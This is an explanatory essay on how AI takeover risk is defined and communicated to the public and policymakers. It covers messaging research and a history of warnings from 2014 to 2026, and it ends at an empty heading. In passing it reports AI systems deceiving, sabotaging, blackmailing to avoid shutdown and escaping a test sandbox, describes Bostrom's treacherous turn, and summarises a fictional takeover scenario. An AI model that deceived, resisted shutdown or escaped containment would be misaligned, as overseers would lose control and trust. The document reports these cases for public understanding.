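# Communicating AI takeover risk to the public and policymakers

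## What is AI takeover risk, and what choices does someone explaining it face?

AI takeover is the possibility that AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest prizes. Bengio and Hinton take an existential threat from AI seriously, while LeCun has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous", as the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*.

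People who think the risk is real usually want governments or companies to act on it, so they need the public or lawmakers to understand the warning. This is harder than with most dangers because nobody has seen an AI takeover, and many people's idea of one comes from films. AI is also already in the news for lost jobs and for chatbots that harm children. So anyone giving the warning has to choose between saying "takeover" plainly, saying something milder, and starting with a problem the audience already knows.

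### Takeover, extinction and loss of control

Bales describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. Disempowerment could mean that AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people, that they leave people unable to feed themselves and build decent lives, or that humans lose their influence over where civilisation goes. Bales calls this last kind disenfranchisement. It is closest to the definition above, and people could still live comfortably under it.

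If AI systems came to run the world's armies, banks and power grids and permanently blocked every attempt to take these back, that would be a takeover, even if they killed nobody. It would also fall under existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for this case, saying that humanity could lose all meaningful influence for good and still survive and prosper. The example does not involve extinction, and it differs from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by making a weapon, because no person directed the seizure. It is also very different from the present harms of AI, meaning those that AI already causes or that many people expect it to cause soon, such as job loss, bias, or damage to children.

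Officials and researchers more often speak of "loss of control" than of takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bloodless takeover would qualify, but so would much smaller events, such as a single system spreading across the internet that nobody can shut down. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that the term usually refers to takeover by AI with the wrong goals. They argue that the idea is broader, since AI could disrupt the things people depend on without gaining control of anything itself.

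Definitions vary a good deal beyond that, including in law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, sort the scenarios they found into three degrees, from minor deviations to events as severe and permanent as human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so a takeover that kills nobody has no clear place in their scheme, even though it would plainly be a takeover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does include this possibility, noting that an irreversible loss of control might end in humanity's complete marginalisation rather than its extinction.

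*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a borderline case, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and the state, but no system ever seizes power. Whether this is a takeover depends on what "against human wishes" means when people agree to each step but would have refused all the steps taken together. Bales sets such cases aside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

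### The basic argument

Bales's version of the argument that AI could take over starts from the prospect that AI systems will outperform people in more and more fields, while companies and armies build them into nearly everything. Some of these systems will pursue goals, because developers find that useful or because training happens to produce it. Money, computing power and political influence help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have a reason to acquire them. Developers do not know how to guarantee that these goals will respect human interests. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. If misaligned systems became strong enough to win a contest with humanity, they could determine the future in ways people would reject. The main dispute is over whether systems that would find power useful will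 try to take it. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but thinks the possibility deserves study. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes models that deceived, sabotaged and blackmailed in staged tests, but says it remains unproven that a model can develop a stable aim of undermining human control.

A speaker who says "AI could kill everyone" has more to prove than one who says "AI could end up in charge". Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances and can adapt after a disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. But a takeover would remove one safeguard against extinction, because, as Bales observes, many decisions today rest with people who care whether humanity continues.

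### What the communicator has to decide

The subtopic is the particular AI risk that a message is about, and there are many to choose from. For an October 2025 study, the research group Clearer Thinking listed 16 concerns about AI, including that AI systems might themselves suffer. The list still left out several concerns that were becoming prominent at the time, including the effects of data centres on nearby communities.

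Someone whose real worry is takeover can choose between two strategies. The direct approach names takeover or extinction as the main reason to act. The indirect approach leads with present harms or misuse, in the hope of winning measures that also reduce takeover risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend an indirect approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that campaigning on everyday concerns such as jobs and children will create public demand that also supports rules against the graver risks. The research firm Engagious favours a mixture in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), with a script that moves from current problems to emerging ones and finally to catastrophe.

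The same subtopic can be framed in many ways. A frame is the way a message presents its subject, through what it stresses and what it leaves out. In a *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a co-author of a report on loss of control says that loss of control in 2026 "isn't about robots taking over" and describes a gradual erosion of human oversight. This frame steers listeners away from film robots, but it may also leave them unaware that some people fear a permanent transfer of power.

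The speaker also has to choose what kind of evidence to use. An argument like the one above has several conditional steps that the audience must follow. A story is easier to follow, but it shows one path in detail, and people may take it for a forecast. With expert opinion, the audience doesn't have to judge the argument for themselves unless they hear from an expert who disagrees. An incident is something that has already happened. Engagious' script uses one in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked outside systems. But any such incident is much smaller than a takeover, so the speaker still has to argue that it is evidence of the larger risk.

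Who delivers the message may matter as much as what it says. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters took their cues mainly from personal contact with opinion leaders in their own communities. Audiences also differ in their knowledge and politics. CSIS judges that policymakers understand misuse better than misalignment, so a briefing for them may have to begin by explaining that AI could cause serious harm without anyone intending it.

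Finally, the communicator has to choose what to ask for, such as a signature on a petition, safety tests before a model's release, or a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. The indirect approach depends heavily on this choice. A law that keeps chatbots from flirting with minors addresses a present harm but does little about takeover, while one that lets a regulator inspect and block dangerous models could help with both.

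### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. By that measure, most Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

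Salience is how high people rank an issue, unprompted, among the problems they care about. Pollsters usually measure it with an open question, such as Gallup's (2026) "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" AI does much worse on salience. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Shortly before the November 2026 US midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI.

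A person can be frightened of AI and still not name it when Gallup asks for the most important problem. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) explains why with a model in which IP = I × P. IP is how much of a problem an issue is to a person, I is how much the issue matters to them, and P is how far things are from what they want. The "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product. Suppose a voter scores AI at 5 for importance and 4 for distance, for a product of 20, and living costs at 5 and 6, for a product of 30. The voter names living costs. If prices then ease and the 6 becomes a 3, the product for living costs falls to 15 and the voter names AI, even though their opinion of AI hasn't changed. Wlezien found the same kind of movement in Gallup's data for 1973 to 2000, when people mentioned the economy more as it weakened. A rise in AI's ranking may therefore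 be partly due to improvement on other issues, and a low ranking does not prove that people are indifferent to AI.

Politicians have good reason to watch salience. Soroka and Wlezien (2009) write in *Adding Issues and Institutions* that people hold opinions on salient issues that shape which party and candidate they support, and that they pay more attention to what politicians do about those issues. A politician who ignores these opinions can lose votes. On other issues, a politician can disappoint a large majority and few of them will notice. A literature review by Burstein, of the University of Washington, found that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy and that salience increases that effect. An article on the political science blog The Loop goes further and calls high salience a necessary but not sufficient condition for opinion to matter. A campaign that raises the share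 of the public worried about takeover from 60% to 70% may therefore change very little for a legislator if nobody ranks the issue as their first or second priority.

### What each kind of test can show

A poll measures how many people give a particular answer to a question at a particular time. Polls that repeat the same wording can track changes in opinion, but they cannot show what caused those changes.

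To measure how a message changes beliefs, researchers need a survey experiment, in which they show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. One group, the control group, sees no message or an irrelevant one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference in their answers afterwards reflects the message. Without a control group, researchers can learn which of two messages did better, but both might have had no effect or done harm.

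*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of a survey experiment, though it concerns AI's economic effects and not takeover. The researchers assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced political statement about automation and AI, or to a control group. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but overall the statements reduced willingness to sign a petition. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Belief, support for a policy and action are separate outcomes, and a message can change one without changing the others. Even good survey experiments are also limited because subjects read what the researchers give them,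 often once, and answer soon afterwards, while a voter at home can scroll past the message.

In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after, say, watching a film. A change in their answers is some evidence that the film influenced them, but other things could also have contributed, such as the news that week or a wish to please whoever is asking.

MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) has people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages each, drawn from a pool of 18, and turned their picks into relative scores. The method separates messages that people would rate about equally on an ordinary scale. The scores show the order of the messages and the size of the gaps between them, but only relative to the rest of the pool, so they don't show how many people, if any,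 a message would persuade.

In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to a script to show their reactions moment by moment. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Campaigners can use the results to see which sentence puts listeners off. But the groups are too small to represent the country, and a listener who approves of a line hasn't necessarily changed their mind.

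Across all of these designs, most researchers have tested messages about "extinction" or "existential risk" rather than takeover, so their results may not apply to messages about takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people turn away from existential risk: they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the subject and their own lives. The first reason would not apply to a message about AI systems that rule without killing anyone. The other two would, perhaps more strongly, since most people find it easier to imagine dying than to imagine humanity losing control of its future. "Existential risk" can also include dangers that don't involve takeover. For example, a respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus is worried about human survival and misuse, but may never have considered AI systems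 taking power for themselves.

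## How have warnings about AI takeover been put to the public since 2014?

From 2014 to 2022, people who feared an AI takeover mostly made their case to researchers, company founders and donors, and many of them thought a public campaign would backfire. In 2023 they started addressing everyone else. Officials then focused on misuse and safety testing, and in 2025 campaigners went back to blunt public warnings. The vocabulary changed at each stage, but the word "takeover" rarely appeared in the statements that thousands of people signed.

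### Speaking to researchers and donors, 2014 to 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the modern argument about AI takeover its first wide readership. It describes an AI that pursues its goal in a way its sponsor would never have wanted. Such an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is too far ahead for anyone to stop. Without that advantage, it may hide its plan until nobody can resist, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". The book already used the word "takeover", in the heading "An AI takeover scenario".

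The book became a best-seller, though Bostrom hadn't set out to start a popular movement. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had pictured the reader as an earlier version of himself. He wanted to draw attention to the risk and break it into problems that academics could work on. By the time of the interview, he thought the area no longer needed more attention, and he worried that AI developers who felt painted as villains might close ranks and deny any risk "so as not to give ammunition to the fear-mongers".

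The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was just as careful with developers. In January 2015 it brought about 70 researchers to Puerto Rico for a three-day conference on AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the organisers invited no reporters so that people could speak candidly. Within days, FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They came closest to discussing control when they wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

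Almost anyone in the field could sign the letter. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the sceptic LeCun, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would later predict that AI will kill everyone. Because the letter was broad enough for all of them to sign, outsiders could learn almost nothing from it about what some of them feared.

The BBC and the technology site CNET ran alarming headlines despite the letter's cautious wording. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, complained to Popular Science that journalists went for the extreme angle of "AI taking over", which was "not that big of a worry for us". Then Elon Musk, another signatory, gave $10 million for the research and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. Reporters probably preferred quoting him to quoting the letter.

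FLI responded by distancing itself from film robots. It announced the first grants from Musk's money the week *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, who said the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Some journalists made the same distinction. Fortune (2015) wrote that Musk and the others were not imagining "the typical Hollywood fare" of terminators and conscious robots, and that their concerns were "more practical in nature". That was a fair description of the grants, which covered such things as law, economics and autonomous weapons. But a reader could easily have concluded that nobody serious was worried about AI turning against human control, even though one of the 37 grants went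 to Yudkowsky's own institute for work on superintelligent systems.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the large funder Open Philanthropy, explained the case against publicity. He feared that raising the profile of the risk would lead to crude media coverage, which would lead to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed the regulation would become hostile to discussing the risk at all. He thought some of this had already happened. He used the mild term "accident risks", which at the extreme meant a highly intelligent system that nobody could check and that pursued a harmful goal. He focused on AI researchers, the audience he cared most about, requesting conversations with 35 of them, particularly likely sceptics, and getting 25.

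Some also feared that publicity would start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article on the movement's insularity, argues that this fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were the kind of elite readers that the quiet approach targeted, so avoiding the general public would not have prevented the company's founding.

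Not everyone accepted the ban on film robots. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* points out that most people will never read *Superintelligence*, while a great many have seen the films. A Terminator comparison probably does more harm than good with technical researchers, but someone trying to reach voters has to weigh its silliness against the audience's familiarity with the plot.

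### "Loss of control" and "extinction" in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could try a capable AI system for themselves. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly.

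The letter presents its warning as a series of questions about whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization." The same paragraph therefore covers a present harm and a permanent loss of human power, and a signatory could be worried about either. Still, the final question is close to a plain description of takeover. The letter also gives a democratic reason for speaking publicly, that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

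A week later in *TIME* magazine, Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, went much further than the pause letter, which had asked whether to run a risk. He wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" to die. The article persuaded at least one outsider. According to Transformer, John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI, came across it and now campaigns on the subject full time.

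The *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, is a single sentence of 22 words. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and it compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to "open up discussion" and let experts see how many others shared their view. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their concerns only in private. One purpose of this public statement was therefore to make experts feel able to voice their concerns to each other.

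The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that no leaders from Meta signed. None of the three executives had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to halt their own work. The extinction statement required no specific action, which made it easier to sign but gave politicians who agreed with it no guidance on what to do.

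The one-sentence statement also doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. When a journalist asked, Hendrycks sent a list of pathways. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the list included AI-designed bioweapons. That pathway involves people misusing AI rather than AI taking over. In the press release, Hendrycks listed "disempowerment" with misinformation among the immediate risks and treated the threat to human existence separately. The most famous warning of the period therefore mentioned extinction, which is one possible result of takeover, but didn't mention takeover itself.

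### Misuse, testing and weapons, 2023 to 2024

Governments responded within months, mainly by asking for tests. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. It defined the models of concern as those that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Only the last of these has much to do with takeover. Two days later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". Both documents included loss of control, but an official with limited time could act on weapons and cyberattacks and feel that the job was mostly done.

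The same pattern held in California in 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047, a bill the governor then vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms". Its leading examples were weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage.

Warnings probably focused on weapons partly for practical reasons. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot helps a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen, and governments already employ people to work on the threat from pathogens. No comparable test existed for whether a 2023 chatbot would one day help to overthrow humanity, and no ministry was responsible for that risk.

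Campaigners also changed their wording. In October 2023 FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice asked for three specific US policies in a joint letter on "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". In February 2024 FLI joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in urging governments to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". That phrase presents the problem as a lack of rules, so readers can accept it without believing anything about what AI systems might try to do.

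In a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post arguing for mass outreach, Wilson writes that existential risk had "mostly dropped out of major media conversations" during these years. His main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. News organisations covered the dispute as a fight over who would run the company and barely mentioned AI risk. Wilson gives no count of articles and wants to persuade readers that outreach is needed, so his claim is best read as an informed impression.

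### Direct warnings return in 2025

By 2024 some specialists thought they had spent too long talking to each other. In a survey that year, described by Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes, and their biggest complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". MIRI, which had regarded mass persuasion as a distraction for most of its existence, turned to public outreach.

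The first big public warning of 2025 was *AI 2027*, a story published in April by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It narrates the next few years almost month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research while racing a Chinese rival, and its researchers find signs that their latest system is misaligned. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on, the system wins the trust of the government and the military, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can understand, and a small committee ends up with enormous power over the world.

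In *AI 2027*, the chapter in which people die is headed "2030: Takeover". The AI systems already control the factories and the armies before anyone dies, so a reader can see that losing control and going extinct are separate events, and that the killing depends on the loss of control. A one-sentence statement cannot show this. *AI 2027* says that it aims for accuracy and does not recommend either of the paths it describes. But the year in its title gave critics an easy way to judge it.

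In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for ordinary readers. They argue that if any group uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. They believe that plain speech works better than a softened version. The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list, and Soares toured with it. In February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the AI race.

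The title makes a much stronger claim than the CAIS sentence of 2023. Wilson cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers, most of whom gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or some other catastrophic outcome. A researcher who says 5% can reasonably call the risk a global priority while rejecting the claim that everyone dies. The title's certainty makes the message memorable, but fewer experts can endorse it.

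The Future of Life Institute's next statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was meant to appeal to as many people as possible. Released on 22 October 2025, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done "safely and controllably". A short note above the text lists reasons people might have for supporting the prohibition, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms, national security and, last, "even potential human extinction", which had been the whole message in 2023.

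That allowed a very mixed group to sign. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. FLI has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

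The signatories described the statement differently, which would have made it hard for a legislator to tell what policy the coalition would accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in FLI's press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies".

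### Video creators and company insiders in 2026

Campaigners also wanted to reach people who don't read the news. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from spring 2026, describes how they began paying people who already had an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that also briefs politicians, had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. FLI had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, and the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks.

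Funding of this kind doesn't always lead to messages about takeover. Frame required its fellows to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, and workplace automation counted. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70% women, mostly covers AI and jobs. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI, told the reporter that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers may notice when a creator doesn't share a sponsor's view.

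Other creators are as blunt as Yudkowsky. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, found that strangers in bars weren't interested in the field's jargon but listened when he said "I think we might all die". Drew Spartz, whose channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. He has since moved on to stories about how superhuman AI could take over the world. View counts like these show that a title or a familiar presenter gets people to click, but not how long people watched or whether anyone left more worried than before.

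Meanwhile, FLI kept widening its coalition. In March 2026 it published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose signatories include labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and accountability for AI companies. The phrase "keeping humans in charge" describes takeover in terms of what people would lose, and it also fits the concerns of workers who don't want to be managed by an algorithm.

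Warnings then began to come from inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Hassabis and Musk had both signed the mildly worded letter of 2015, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement.

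Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The 2023 letter asked every lab to stop for at least twice as long, but it was a single, voluntary request, while Amodei's wait would be required by law and could apply repeatedly. People may find a company boss who asks for limits on his own industry more believable than an activist, or they may suspect that he wants rules that keep competitors out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the second view and called the plan "regulatory capture".

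### Which words describe a takeover?

The term "extinction" in these statements excludes a takeover that kills nobody, while "loss of control of our civilization" covers one well. "Superintelligence" refers to the feared technology without specifying the harm, so a bishop and a computer scientist can sign the same statement with different harms in mind. "Pace" refers to the remedy and sounds more moderate than "pause", and someone who hears only the slogan could think the problem is one of scheduling.

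None of the four big FLI and CAIS statements from 2015 to 2025 uses the word "takeover". Specialists did use the word among themselves. For example, a reading list from Open Philanthropy, a funder that had been wary of publicity in 2016, includes a 2022 post by its employee Ajeya Cotra, whose title says that the easiest path to transformative AI "likely leads to AI takeover". The statements probably avoid the word because they needed signatures, and "takeover" commits signatories to a particular claim about what AI systems will do. Books, scenarios and videos have room to explain how a takeover might happen, and the public has mostly met the word there.

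## Is takeover neglected in public messages and policy debate?

People who fear an AI takeover often complain that hardly anyone in power talks about it. This is hard to check, because a text can be about takeover without using the word, and a group that never mentions the risk may have considered and rejected it. Takeover is nearly absent from the texts that governments agreed in 2026. It gets a small but growing share of attention in the US Congress, and by September 2026 warnings that came close to describing a takeover were making headlines.

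### Counting words in UN submissions

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie makes a detailed case that takeover risk is neglected. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk. He argues that specialists already know enough to reduce the danger, and that governments fail to act because most of the people who make and enforce AI policy do not believe the danger exists. He acknowledges that his think tank does the kind of advocacy he wants more of, and tells readers to "discount accordingly".

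His best-known figures come from written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, charities and academics sent these in beforehand, and his team searched 1,534 of them for particular terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

| Term | Submissions | Share of 1,534 |
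|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 33.8% |
| biorisk | 32 | 2.1% |
| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1.0% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1.0% |
| "takeover" | 1 | 0.07% |

In a footnote, Segerie explains that his team "matched on exact strings". He lists no synonyms, and some terms can match far more than others. "Cyber" also occurs in "cybersecurity", "cyberattack" and "cybercrime", so a search for it probably finds nearly everyone who wrote about computer security. A search for "takeover" misses "AI could take over", "loss of control", "disempowerment" and "rogue AI", along with anything in another language. A string search also can't distinguish a person who warns of superintelligence from one who calls it a fantasy.

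A commenter under the post, who goes by cloud, instead had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check each submission for concerns about loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar risks. The model found 108 submissions (7%) that raised such concerns, and a smaller number that mentioned them neutrally or sceptically. The African Union warned that an AI system might use deception to avoid being shut down. The G20 Interfaith Forum wrote that "the disempowerment of humans seems extremely likely on our current course". Both statements are about AI systems escaping or displacing human control, but a search for "takeover" would miss them.

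Segerie replied that loss of control is broader than existential risk. He used another AI model to recheck 64 submissions that his team's software had tagged under "AI pursuing its own goals". About nine mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence, or 0.6% of all submissions. He then added the 7% figure to his post.

The number of submissions that raise takeover, as this reference defines it, probably lies between those counts. The 108 may be too many, since they include South Korea's AI safety institute, and the sentence quoted from its submission warns only that some risks may become impossible to reduce after a tipping point. Segerie's nine come from a smaller pool and were counted only if they used openly existential language, which may exclude submissions that are concerned about takeover. Even the sentence quoted from the Machine Intelligence Research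 Institute, whose president co-wrote a book predicting that everyone will die, refers only to systems that developers cannot "reliably predict, audit, or correct". Takeover is therefore more common in the submissions than a single hit suggests, perhaps many times more, but it is still rare. Even using the count of 108, about five submissions mention "cyber" for each one that raises loss of control.

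Segerie treats the low number as a sign that organisations censor themselves, but some plainly disagree with him about priorities. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the UN to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and deal with harms people already suffer, such as the exploitation of data workers and violence against women, rather than "hypothetical future risks".

The mix of contributors matters too. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Countries without enough electricity or computing power have an obvious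 reason to write about those. And since at most 7% of submissions raise loss of control, the groups that ranked safety first must usually have meant something else by it.

### What governments agreed to write down

In a declaration issued in Paris on 29 May, the G7's digital and technology ministers (2026) wrote that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They included a long section on children's safety online, covering grooming, compulsive use and chatbots that manipulate minors. They did not mention loss of control, and came closest when they wrote that AI systems may introduce risks arising from "design flaws".

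National leaders followed much the same agenda at their summit in Évian in June. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chiefs had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Tanner and colleagues describe a working lunch about regulation, networks and infrastructure. Apart from child safety, the summit's AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

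The UN meeting in July ended similarly. Its co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, none of which was loss of control. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises them as AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

But diplomats put into a joint text only what everyone in the room will accept, so readers can't tell whether delegates raised loss of control and failed to agree on it. At the Geneva meeting, a UN scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio presented a report to all 193 member states. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report found that AI agents were rapidly getting better at long software tasks while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. Anyone who read only the co-chairs' four points would not know that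 governments had heard this.

Other official documents do refer to control. In July 2026 the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai called for measures to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes unofficial dialogues whose participants called for global action against unacceptable risks "such as misuse and loss of control". These mentions are brief and could cover anything from a faulty power-grid controller to the end of human rule. Still, they show that the idea appears in diplomatic language, although a search for "takeover" would miss it.

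Segerie and the policy writer Dean Ball offer different explanations for why takeover so rarely gets further in policy debate. Segerie guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This fits with CSIS's judgement that policymakers understand misuse better than misalignment. Ball found after a global AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite, because they hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Segerie discusses this as an objection to his own view. If Ball is right, many officials have heard the warning but dismissed it because of who was giving it.

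### Who speaks up, and who keeps quiet

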